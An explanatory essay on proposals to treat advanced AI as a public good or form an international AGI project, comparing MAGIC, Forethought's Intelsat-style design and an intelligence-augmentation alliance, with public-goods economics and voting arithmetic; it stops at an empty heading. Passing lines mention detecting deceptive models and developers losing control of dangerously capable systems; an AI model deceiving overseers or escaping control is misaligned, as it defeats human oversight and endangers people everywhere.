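# Proposals to make advanced AI a public good or to form an alliance for intelligence augmentation, and why they struggle for political support

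## What is being proposed, and the ideas needed to judge it

Two families of proposals would take advanced artificial intelligence (AI) out of a race between companies and states. In the first, governments build AI or share it as a public good, so that its benefits do not depend on who owns it. In the second, governments limit AI and work together to raise human intelligence, so that people can still steer machines or match them. Both respond to the fact that a few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time) and control most of the machinery behind it.

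### Who holds frontier AI

Training and running these systems takes computing capacity, or "compute", which is easier to count than talent or know-how. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records and production data, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. Other countries have the remaining fifth or so.

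Ownership is just as narrow. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, by the count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), but that count leaves out smuggled chips, and the omission is a large one. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, perhaps a third of all the compute in the country. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of measurement.)

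The companies that build the leading AI models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had the use of about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are median estimates with wide margins, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. A government that wanted to bring one of these developers into public hands might therefore find that another company owned the chips.

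China looks closer to the United States when one counts models instead of chips. The United States released 50 notable AI models in 2025, China 30 and South Korea 5, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* page gives 59 for the United States and 35 for China, a similar ratio. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have also trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026).

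For most other states, the obstacle is money. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the largest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or about 2% of US GDP. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) put the European Union's share of world compute at 5%. They doubt that any mid-sized economy could stay at the frontier using only its own compute without something like a wartime economy.

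### The two proposals

The first family of proposals would give governments, or a body they own, the role that companies now have in AI. The most ambitious version is a joint project that would build frontier AI on behalf of several states, and in some versions only this project would be allowed to do so. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* describes one design, modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that set up the first global network of communications satellites. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.) In Forethought's summary, the United States would lead and non-members would share broadly in the benefits. Abecassis and colleagues would instead have the middle powers, countries with money and talent for AI but without American or Chinese computing resources, pool their chips, researchers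 and data. Less ambitious proposals aim at public AI, meaning publicly funded models and computing that anyone can use and that are accountable to public bodies. Supporters of all these proposals object to a few owners setting the terms of access to AI.

The second family of proposals would hold AI back and make people smarter. An augmentation alliance would be a group of states that jointly fund, govern and share ways of raising human intelligence, usually alongside limits on AI. It has no agreed charter, so readers have to piece the proposal together from several authors. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the main argument for it in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that today's researchers are nowhere near solving the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's aims match what people intend.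 They think researchers a step or two beyond Einstein might solve it given years or decades, but that work on superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task, would have to stop first. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) argues more broadly that a smarter and richer humanity would have less reason to gamble on dangerous AI and more capacity to police those who would.

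*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out the proposed limits on AI in detail. It describes a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. The augmentation half of the proposal has no comparable text. Yudkowsky and Soares appeal to funders, researchers and policymakers, and tsvibt wants the technology to be widely available, but neither text specifies which states would pay, who would run the programme or who would receive the treatment first. The alliance is therefore a much less finished proposal than the joint project, and some objections to it are really objections to these gaps. The circle of authors is also small. Yudkowsky founded the institute where Scher and colleagues work, and tsvibt gives Yudkowsky's endorsement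 as one reason to believe in the idea.

### Four kinds of good

People who call AI a public good often mean only that it should benefit everybody. A 2024 *Taipei Times* op-ed supporting a United Nations role said that AI's potential "makes it a global public good". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the sociologist Alondra Nelson sponsored a similar declaration, whose signatories included officials from Alibaba and IBM, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"*. Economists use the phrase more strictly, classifying goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether an owner can exclude people.

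| Kind of good | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can an owner shut people out? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private good | Yes | Yes | A sandwich |
| Club good | No, short of overcrowding | Yes | A film on a subscription service |
| Common-pool good | Yes | No, or only at great cost | Fish in the open sea |
| Public good | No | No | Street lighting |

Who pays for a good does not affect how it is classified. A school lunch is a private good even when the government provides it free, because two children cannot eat the same one. A good can also move from one row of the table to another. Early television broadcasts were a public good, because anyone with an aerial could watch and no viewer weakened the signal for others. When broadcasters began scrambling the signal and selling decoders, the programmes became a club good. The owner of a trained AI model can similarly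 sell access to it or let anyone download it, so working out which parts of AI are public goods takes some effort.

The classification matters because public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit without paying towards it. Suppose a hundred households need a flood embankment that costs $100,000 and would save each of them $3,000 in damage. If every household pays $1,000, each comes out $2,000 ahead. But a household that doesn't pay comes out $3,000 ahead if its neighbours build the embankment anyway, because the embankment protects its house too. A household that pays when too few others do may lose its $1,000. Each household therefore has a reason not to pay, and the embankment may never be built even though all hundred would be better off with it.

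A village council can solve this problem with a tax, but no authority can tax states, so they rely on treaties, side payments and pressure. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) looks for lessons in climate change, nuclear safety and global health, where governments have faced the same problem. It treats AI safety, rather than AI itself, as the public good, which is a narrower claim than the op-ed's. States can also exclude those that don't pay, which turns the public good into a club good. Anyone designing a joint AI project therefore faces a difficult choice, because the more freely the project shares its benefits with outsiders, the less reason they have to join and pay.

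### Two senses of augmentation

Intelligence augmentation means raising what human minds can do, and the idea is about as old as AI. In 1956 a workshop at Dartmouth College set out to describe intelligence so precisely that a machine could simulate it. Other researchers of the period wanted machines that would work with people, and *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) traces that history. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby looked for intelligence in the interaction between person and machine. In 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider called for a "symbiosis" of people and computers and hoped that "the resulting partnership will think as no human brain has ever thought". Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart proposed a systematic programme for "augmenting human intellect", and his laboratory later invented the computer mouse.

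Licklider and Engelbart wanted to give people better tools without changing their brains. The other sense of augmentation covers changes to the brain or its biology, for instance through implants or genetic engineering. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, illustrate the difference with a calculator. Someone who uses one to multiply two long numbers gets the right answer but is no better at mathematics than before. They reserve "enhancement" for technology that improves some aspect of a person's functioning beyond the normal, or gives the person a capability that normal people lack. Their broader term, "intellectual augmentation", covers any technological improvement in decision-making or mental performance, including improvements that leave the person's own functioning unchanged.

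The boundary is not perfectly sharp, and brain-computer interfaces, which link a brain directly to a computer, can fall on either side of it. One device might stimulate the brain to improve concentration, while another might only detect wandering attention and sound an alert. Erler and Müller count both as augmentation of attention, though the second is much closer to a tool. They also address a challenge to the calculator example from philosophers who hold that a tool can become part of its user's mind.

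The distinction matters for the alliance, though, because its advocates mean augmentation in the second sense. AI companies already sell the first kind, and a state that wanted more of it could buy subscriptions, which would deepen its dependence on the companies. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets the target at many people seven standard deviations above the average in cognitive ability. On a normal curve, about one person in a billion is at least six standard deviations above the average and roughly one in a trillion is at least seven above, so one would expect about eight people alive today at the first level and none at the second. Yudkowsky and Soares see a possible role for narrow AI in speeding up the biotechnology, but they rule out handing the alignment problem itself to AI, since a system able to solve it would already be clever enough to be dangerous.

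### Would it work, would it be good, would governments adopt it?

Political feasibility is how likely governments are to adopt a proposal and keep to it, given who must agree and what they want. It is easily confused with whether the proposal would achieve its aim if governments carried it out, and with whether the result would be worth the drawbacks. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if it came into force today, but they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist. The essay by tsvibt deals almost entirely with whether smarter people would make the world safer. Someone could accept its whole argument and still expect no parliament to fund intelligence augmentation.

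Authors use the word "feasible" to mean different things. When Abecassis and colleagues write that a partnership of middle powers can "feasibly" produce frontier models, they mean chiefly that the members have enough chips and talent between them. Whether their governments would pay for it is a separate question. Forethought tentatively calls an international project "the most desirable feasible proposal", which combines a judgement of value with a judgement of likelihood. The two can conflict, because a designer can often make a scheme easier to adopt by giving up part of what made it attractive. Forethought considers an American-led project more feasible than one under the United Nations, for example, but also less legitimate and less likely to include China.

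Feasibility also changes with events. A forcing event is a sudden outside shock that makes inaction worse for governments than action. Governments must then respond urgently, so what they do depends heavily on which plans have already been drafted. A policy window, a term from the political scientist John Kingdon, is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. A disaster or a change of government can open one.

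## Whether advanced AI can be a public good

In February 2026, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that some countries and companies see AI as a "strategic asset" that they must develop in secret. He said that India thinks differently, that AI will benefit the world only if people share it, and that millions of young programmers can make it safer and better when code is open. In the official English text (PMINDIA, 2026), he asks his audience to resolve to "develop AI as a Global Common Good".

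Two days later the participants issued the New Delhi Declaration. Fortune (2026) counted 88 countries and organisations behind it, while India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 92, including the United States, China and Russia. The United States and China both signed this text about sharing AI's benefits, which is some evidence of the idea's appeal. But signing created no obligations, so no government has to provide chips, models or money. The signatories "take note of" a voluntary charter on wider access to basic AI resources and a voluntary "Global AI Impact Commons", through which countries can copy uses of AI that have worked elsewhere.

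### The argument from shared resources

Modi's speech gave little reason to think that countries could share AI successfully, but a column published the same day in The Indian Express offered one. *AI should be global commons. PM Modi’s MANAV can lead the way* (2026), by a defence and technology policy adviser, based its case on the work of Elinor Ostrom, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2009.

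Ostrom spent much of her career answering the biologist Garrett Hardin. In 1968 Hardin argued that people who share a pasture will ruin it, because each herder keeps all the profit from an extra animal and bears only a fraction of the damage. He saw two remedies, private ownership and state control. Ostrom found many communities that had managed without either. *Revisiting the Commons*, a 1999 paper by Ostrom, Burger and colleagues, compares the grasslands where Russia, China and Mongolia meet. Mongolia let herders keep their traditional system of group property and seasonal movement, and about a tenth of its pasture had degraded. About three-quarters had degraded on the Russian side, which had state collectives, and more than a third on the Chinese side, which had tried collectives and then private plots.

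The communities that succeeded tended to know who was entitled to use the resource and to have rules that suited local conditions. Their users tended to have the power to change those rules, watch one another, punish violations lightly at first and more heavily later, and have inexpensive ways to settle disputes. The column argues that nations could govern open models, shared computing, multilingual datasets and safety standards in the same way, under a "Global AI Commons Treaty" within the United Nations.

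Self-interested parties can share things without a ruler over them, and even conversation helps. Ostrom (2009) reported in *Beyond Markets and States* on laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from a common pool. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more in total, although standard game theory predicts that unenforceable promises change nothing.

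The argument fits AI less well than it fits pasture, though. Ostrom and colleagues pay close attention to the nature of the resource, including whether people can measure it, whether it moves, and how fast it grows back, although the column credits Ostrom with the insight that the design of governance matters more. They also describe two ways to free-ride on a commons: taking too much and failing to help with upkeep. Herders have to worry about both. Downloading an AI model doesn't deplete it, so nobody needs to ration copies. The difficulty is getting someone to pay for the model and then give others access.

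Garrido-Merchán (2026) replies in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that copying a dataset does not use it up, but the people who clean it, document it, host it and defend its licence have limited time, and the dataset deteriorates without their work. That is true, and it means Ostrom's principles apply to more cases, but it does not settle who pays.

Hardin described an open pasture that anyone may use, and Ostrom agreed that it would probably end badly. Her successful cases also had a boundary between members and non-members. In that respect, a commons on her pattern is more like a well-run club than something that belongs to all humanity.

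Ostrom's own writings differ on how far her lessons apply globally. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons*, which she wrote with Michael McGinnis, argues that local and international problems share the same logic, but Ostrom (2008) acknowledged that effective governance had proved harder to establish globally than locally. Ostrom and colleagues found that agreement is harder to reach when a resource is large and complex, when its users understand it differently and when their interests differ widely. That is a fair description of AI as the US and Chinese governments see it. The New Delhi Declaration also lacks two of the conditions on Ostrom's list, monitoring of the signatories and penalties. The column's author knows that a declaration is the easy part and calls for a body with enforcement powers, but none of the 92 endorsers has agreed to one.

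### Three meanings of the phrase

People who disagree about whether AI is a public good often mean different things by the term. Economists use it strictly for a good that is open to everyone and is not diminished by use. Others mean something the state provides, or something that serves the public interest regardless of who owns it.

Modi mostly meant the public interest. The summit's motto was "welfare for all, happiness for all", and the Declaration uses the phrases "public interest" and "commons" but not "public good". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for AI to be "harnessed for the public good", which in that sentence means for everyone's benefit.

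At another session of the summit, Modi announced that a government programme already offered 38,000 GPUs, the chips that run AI, and would add 24,000 within six months, with low rates for startups (PMINDIA, *PM’s remarks in Leaders’ Plenary Session during the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In *If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) conclude that open AI models need the support of public infrastructure and institutions, like those that produced Switzerland's Apertus model. They argue that free software could spread by itself because an ordinary computer could run it, whereas AI models need data and computing power that only a few organisations can supply.

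The United Nations has a category, the "digital public good", that combines parts of these meanings. To qualify, a product must pass nine tests, which include an open licence, relevance to the UN's development goals and a design that avoids harm. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports that the register held 241 items at the start of 2026, and a foreword to the report adds that no AI system has gained formal recognition. Developers often cannot show where their training data came from, and much of the harm an AI system does appears only when people use it. A model could be free for anyone to copy and still fail these tests, so they differ from the economists' definition of a public good.

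An editorial in The Telegraph (India) the same month applied the economist's definition of a public good and was more sceptical than Modi. It called the label premature for AI because AI uses finite chips and energy, its owners restrict access through prices and licences, and even open models require capital and expertise. It allowed that open benchmarks, safety protocols and shared digital infrastructure could come close to being public goods if states paid for them.

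Only the economist's meaning of "public good" explains why states might fail to provide something they all want. A government can endorse AI in the public interest without giving anything up, which may be partly why 92 parties did.

### The economist's test, layer by layer

The result of the test depends on which part of AI is considered. Chips are a private good because a chip that is busy with one person's question cannot work on another's, and its owner can refuse anyone. The electricity that runs them is also a private good. Garrido-Merchán calls computing power the most clearly rival of the five layers that make up AI and, drawing on earlier work, explains that it is also easy to control because chips are easy to detect and count, and very few manufacturers make the advanced ones. India's subsidised GPUs are still private goods, as free school lunches are, because an hour of GPU time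 that one startup uses is unavailable to another.

A closed model is a club good. Its developer can serve one more customer without making the model worse for the rest, at least until the chips run short, but people without an account cannot use it. Governments can also restrict access, and Blomquist and colleagues cite the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict the transfer of AI technology abroad.

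Open-weight models come much closer to the definition. Once a developer posts the weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves), anyone can copy them and nobody can recall the copies. A licence gives people permission to run a model but not the means, and according to the forewords to the report by Stinckwich and colleagues, the data, computing and skills are concentrated elsewhere. Nor can people with bad intentions be excluded, and officials of the Asian Development Bank, which commissioned that report, warn that a demand for full openness could increase misuse. A developer that releases one model openly is also free to charge for the next.

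Safety research is a public good once it is published, since a finding about how to detect a deceptive model remains just as useful to one laboratory after another has read it. Before publication, its owner can exclude others by keeping it secret. Technical standards are also public goods, and they become more valuable as more people follow them. However, a certificate of compliance is excludable, and so is any market that admits only certified products.

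The purest public good on the list is a lower risk of catastrophe. If developers avoid losing control of a dangerously capable system, people in every country are safer, and nobody can withhold that safety from those whose governments didn't contribute.

| Layer | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can anyone shut others out? | Nearest kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and electricity | Yes | Yes | Private good |
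| Closed models | Only when chips run short | Yes | Club good |
| Open-weight models | No, but running them takes chips | Not after release | Public good that is costly to use |
| Safety research | No | Only before publication | Public good once published |
| Standards | No | Not from the text, but from certification | Public good, with a club good attached |
| Lower risk of catastrophe | No | No | Public good |

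Frontier AI, as companies now sell it, is therefore a club good that depends on private goods such as chips. A treaty could change who owns it and who can use it, but serving more people would still require more chips, and someone would have to decide how to divide them.

### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues make the narrower claim that safety is the public good, which they reach by separating a good from the tools that produce it. They begin with something everyone needs and describe it both as access to a benefit and as freedom from a harm. For the climate, that means clean air and freedom from climate disasters. They then check whether the benefit is non-rival and non-excludable. They list the tools for providing it separately, such as agreements to cut emissions, and these need not pass the same test. For example, a monitoring centre may be expensive, crowded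 and closed to outsiders even though everyone benefits from the safety it produces.

The group applies this method to AI and gets seven candidate public goods. Four come from earlier international statements: technical safety, scientific understanding, the capacity to govern AI and the infrastructure to develop it. Participants at a workshop in December 2024 added human agency, a shared stock of safety knowledge and AI systems that benefit humanity. The group does not choose between the seven, though some are much weaker than others by the economist's standard. Development infrastructure, for instance, is called non-excludable because basic capabilities would be available to all, but that is only how its supporters hope it will be run, and an owner could still exclude people. Technical safety meets the standard better because its benefits cross borders whatever the owner wants.

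In their account, the public-good label is useful because it explains why companies and states acting alone will spend too little on safety, which supports a case for public money and coordination. They also warn that if safety is everyone's responsibility, the few companies and states that build dangerous systems may feel less pressure to act. Companies may do less research if they expect to have to share their findings for free. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will hold back their development, as some suspected of limits on emissions.

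Another problem is that some safety work also makes AI more capable, so a government that publishes it may be helping a competitor. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing protocols, incident response plans, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content are fairly easy to separate from capabilities, but that alignment research and reliability improvements are not. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines four areas of research for this danger and for the risk of exposing sensitive information, and finds that the risk varies between them. The Singapore scientists name certain verification methods, risk-management standards and risk evaluations as areas where even competitors stand to gain from working together. States could therefore share some safety work without much worry, but not some of the research that matters most.

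### Ten states and a shared bill

Suppose ten equal states can each pay 4 towards a joint safety programme, and each contribution is worth 1 to every state, whether or not it pays. If all ten pay, each spends 4 and receives 10, for a net gain of 6. If one state refuses while the other nine pay, it spends nothing and receives 9.

A state's own contribution costs it 4 and brings it 1, so paying leaves it 3 worse off whatever the others do. Calling the programme a global public good does not change these numbers. All ten governments can do the same calculation, so none of them pays, and each ends up with 0 instead of the 6 it would have gained if all had paid.

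If members can keep the benefits to themselves, each state in a club of *n* receives *n* and pays 4, for a net gain of *n* − 4, while outsiders get nothing. A club of four breaks even. A fifth state gains 1 by joining and a tenth gains 6, so a state gains by joining whenever the club, counting the newcomer, has at least five members. A lone member would lose 3, but a treaty can protect the founders by requiring no payments until five states have signed.

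Excluding non-members solves the political problem, but it also means the programme is no longer a public good. The five members of the smallest worthwhile club make a net gain of 5 in total. If they let the other five states benefit for free, those states would gain 25 in total and the members would lose nothing. But a member could then quit, stop paying and still receive 4 from the remaining contributors, compared with the 1 it nets by staying. Exclusion keeps members paying because those who quit lose the benefits.

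Some designers try to get around this by tying the two kinds of good together. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes an international safety project that would publish its safety findings for everyone but reserve commercially valuable inventions for its members, who would own them collectively or license them cheaply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that a coalition of democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the services meet verifiable safety standards. In the ten-state example, any members-only benefit worth more than 3 would make it worth paying, even with the safety benefits open to all. Joint AI projects could offer members access to a powerful model, which could be worth much more than that.

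Real states are unequal, which can help. If one large state valued its own contribution at 5, it would contribute regardless of what the others did. Blomquist and colleagues think great powers may sometimes provide AI safety this way, by setting and enforcing standards that suit them. They add that great powers acting separately can push one another into a race, which would undo some of the benefit.

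### Total effort, best effort and weakest member

The example assumes that contributions add up, so nine payers do nine-tenths as much good as ten. Many public goods do not work that way, which affects who has to agree. Blomquist and colleagues describe three ways contributions can combine and find parts of AI safety that fit each.

Some public goods depend on everyone's combined effort. Their AI example is developing common standards for assessing safety, which they compare with controlling the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Both the producing and the consuming countries had to take part in that effort. Free-riding is the main danger here, as in the ten-state example.

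Other public goods depend on the best single effort. If one laboratory found a reliable way to prove mathematically that an AI system would behave as intended, the rest of the world could use the method without repeating the work. One good programme might be worth more than ten half-funded ones. One rich state could pay for such a programme alone, so a broad alliance is least necessary for goods of this kind.

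Goods of the last kind are limited by the weakest member's effort. The usual example is disease control, since an outbreak can spread from the one country that has no surveillance. Free-riding is much less attractive in such cases. Suppose that each of the ten states receives 10 if all of them pay their 4, and nothing if any one refuses. A state that trusts the other nine will pay, because it nets 6 by paying and gets 0 by refusing, but a state that expects even one refusal will keep its 4. The members therefore need confidence in one another, which requires verification, and perhaps money for any member that cannot afford its share.

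A lower risk of catastrophe is mostly a weakest-member good, at least among those able to build dangerous systems. Nine cautious developers do not protect anyone from a tenth who loses control of a sufficiently powerful AI. Since a few companies in two countries build nearly all frontier AI, a small number of governments could in principle address most of the danger. They may not have long, because open models follow closely behind closed ones, and each release adds to the number of people whose carelessness could endanger others.

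All this reasoning depends on governments believing that they share the danger. The Singapore scientists argue that even a sceptical government has reason to care, because a few prominent accidents anywhere could turn the public against a technology everywhere. But a government that thinks catastrophe unlikely and expects a decisive advantage from getting ahead will see its rival's caution as a chance to pull away rather than a reason to be cautious too.

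## A single international project to build advanced AI

A government that slows down for safety may let a rival take the lead. Supporters of a single international project want to remove this competition by having one body, owned by many states, build the most advanced AI and share the benefits. Whether this would make the world safer depends a great deal on who controls the body, and the published designs differ widely on this point.

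### One laboratory and a ban on the rest

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most sweeping design. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train AI above a set amount of computing. Its member states would outlaw larger training runs everywhere else and order cloud providers to refuse them. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as ones that read medical scans or detect fraud. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that testing a finished model may be too late, because a system can acquire dangerous abilities during training. They think someone must be able to stop the training, and that this requires a single, closely watched facility.

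MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and try to rebuild them so that people could prove their limits. They would move on to stronger models only if this worked, and would stop if it failed. The first products would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which members could share at almost no cost. General-purpose systems, and the profits from them, would come later.

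The ban relies on computing power to measure how dangerous a model is. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a count of the arithmetic operations in a training run. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so members would have to keep lowering the limit, and the paper accepts that this may eventually stop working. Such limits also become outdated quickly. A draft treaty published by the research group Forethought in January 2026 sets the threshold at 10²⁷, a thousand times higher, though that limit works somewhat differently.

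Security is another difficulty, because MAGIC is meant to belong to everyone but would also be very closely guarded. It would be disconnected from the internet, and its scientists would accept monitoring of their private lives and possible imprisonment for disclosing secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban and share the benefits, but would admit few people to the research. They point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, secret even though 130,000 people worked on it.

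That example is less reassuring than it sounds, because the project's secrecy worked better against the people who should have been overseeing it than against a determined rival. Soviet spies inside the project passed on details of the bomb. The philosopher Nick Bostrom notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) that Vice President Harry Truman did not learn of the project until President Roosevelt had died.

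Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly set aside political feasibility. They do sketch how the project might begin, with the United States and a few other countries banning large training runs at home and then building a treaty on those bans. They also imagine the United States and China championing the project, but they don't explain why either government would shut down its own leading developers.

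### A partnership for access

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a much milder design, the Frontier AI Collaborative, which would leave AI companies in business. Governments and companies would run it together, and it would pay developers for access to their models or for systems suited to languages and places the market neglects. One precedent is Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which negotiates bulk contracts with drug makers on behalf of poorer countries.

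Governments could also use the Collaborative for political ends, offering its technology as a reward to states that accept rules on AI, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank holds nuclear material for countries that need it. If a neutral coalition had powerful AI, losing the race would matter less to everyone else. The coalition could use its systems defensively, for instance to repair security holes in power grids.

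The paper acknowledges several problems with the Collaborative. A country without reliable electricity or trained staff would gain little from access to a model, and other kinds of aid might help it more. An AI capable enough to stabilize relations between states could also be misused, and each new user would make it harder to protect. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude some states or admit only those that accept its rules. It looks easier to set up than MAGIC because it doesn't require any company to stop its work, but for the same reason it would not end the race.

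### How the United States came to share its satellites

A joint AI project would need the leading power to give up some control. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a case in which the United States did so. In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, and the report he received recommended a moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. The United States was behind in the space race generally but ahead in communications satellites, so the satellite system offered a quick victory.

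In August 1962 the Communications Satellite Act provided for a private company, COMSAT, to build the system with other countries. According to COMSAT (1978), the company was formed on February 1, 1963. In August 1964 the United States, several European nations, Canada, Japan and Australia signed the interim agreements that created Intelsat. Intelsat launched its first satellite the next year and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

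The United States chose to share the satellite system, though no ally had forced it to. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology. The US government wanted to win over developing countries, which would have been harder with a system imposed by Americans. It also needed other countries to build ground stations or let someone else build them. And it wanted to forestall AT&T, the telephone company, which was planning its own satellite network that would probably have served mainly rich countries.

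The members shared control unequally. Votes depended on use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start, and under the rules its share could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of allies with 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, the requirement dropped to 8.5% after sixty days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

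The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. Its negotiators expected the American lead to shrink, so they tried to make the interim period last as long as possible. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%, took management away from COMSAT and made it easier for members to set up regional systems. Those systems, and later fibre-optic cables, took much of Intelsat's business. After the Cold War, the United States had less reason to use satellites to win friends, and governments privatised Intelsat in 2001.

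Forethought calls this a proof of concept, and it is good evidence that a dominant state will sometimes share control that it could have kept. But the United States shared control to win goodwill. It also gave up its majority when its lead was fading, whereas a lead in AI might grow, and Forethought acknowledges that Washington might then be less willing to promise to give up later influence. Armed forces could run separate satellites for their secret traffic, but the military uses of a general-purpose AI are much harder to separate.

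The allies have one advantage that they lacked with satellites, which the United States could build without their technology. It needs chips from TSMC in Taiwan to build AI, and TSMC needs machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's own proposal, in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), applies this history to AGI, defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Its central idea is to give other countries real influence over a few decisions and let the United States make the rest.

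The project would have nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four would be the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, included because the chip industry depends on them. Forethought divides the ownership as follows.

| Owner | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
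| The other eight founders, together | 15% |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Countries and companies that buy in later | 23% |

Forethought leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make it easier for China to join. This is awkward because Forethought describes the role of Taiwan's TSMC in the supply chain as irreplaceable for now. Taiwan could buy shares later under the name "Chinese Taipei".

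The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt. This would bring advanced AI sooner, but Forethought argues that it would also help with safety. A developer far ahead of everyone else could pause without losing its lead at the most dangerous point, when AI begins to speed up its own improvement, and even a few months' pause could be very valuable. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, after which governments might find it politically impossible to outspend the companies.

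Members would also agree to restrict frontier training outside the project, but less tightly than under MAGIC. Under the draft treaty, anyone in a member country who wanted to exceed 10²⁷ FLOP would need the project's approval and would have to accept oversight to verify that the model was not gaining the ability to automate a meaningful share of AI research. The project would have a monopoly on that ability, the one Forethought fears most. Companies could still train very large models for other purposes, which leaves the industry some reason to cooperate.

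### Releasing a model: one vote

Under Forethought's proposal, major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. These include whether to publish a new model's weights, whether to deploy a model, and what basic principles it should follow. Most other decisions need only a simple majority, which the United States has by itself.

If the United States wanted to publish, its 52% of the votes would leave it 14.67 percentage points short of the required two-thirds. The other eight founders hold 15% between them, so if they all agreed, the total would be 67% and no other country's vote would be needed. Forethought doesn't say how the eight would divide these votes, but an equal split would give each 1.875%. If Germany then refused, the total would fall to 65.125%, and the United States would need another 1.54 points from the other shareholders.

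Now suppose that the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea also refuse. The four chip countries together have only 7.5% of the votes, but the proposal fails even if every other shareholder supports it, because only five of the nine founders agree and the rule requires six. This gives the allies a check on the United States.

The check appears in Forethought's main description of the plan but not in its draft treaty, which requires only two-thirds of the votes. Under the draft, the United States could outvote the chip countries if it kept the support of the other four Five Eyes countries and won 7.17 points from other members.

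It might not even need to do that. Companies can buy some of the last 23% but can't vote, and Forethought doesn't specify whether their shares still count towards the total. If they don't, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, which is enough to make every major decision without its partners' agreement. It could have the same share of the vote on the first day, before anyone had bought those shares.

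The shareholders other than the United States together have 48%, so they could not win even an ordinary vote against American wishes.

### Why Washington might agree

Forethought lists political feasibility as its first requirement, ahead of preventing a race or a dictatorship. That explains much of the design, including the American majority and the decision to put half the project's data centres in the United States.

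The United States would share the cost, attract researchers who might not work for a purely American project, and secure its supply of chips. Allies could also apply pressure by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment, sell it to China instead, or build a rival project of their own. Forethought admits that many of these demands are "far outside the current realm of likelihood".

Forethought thinks an international project would become more realistic if leaders came to believe that AI was about to improve itself very rapidly, because every country would then fear losing its power altogether. If leaders expect AI to matter only about as much as electricity did, the main attraction of a joint project is sharing the cost. Forethought thinks leaders are more likely to hold this second view, so its claim that the plan is feasible depends largely on a change of mind that it doesn't expect.

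### Outsiders, and China in particular

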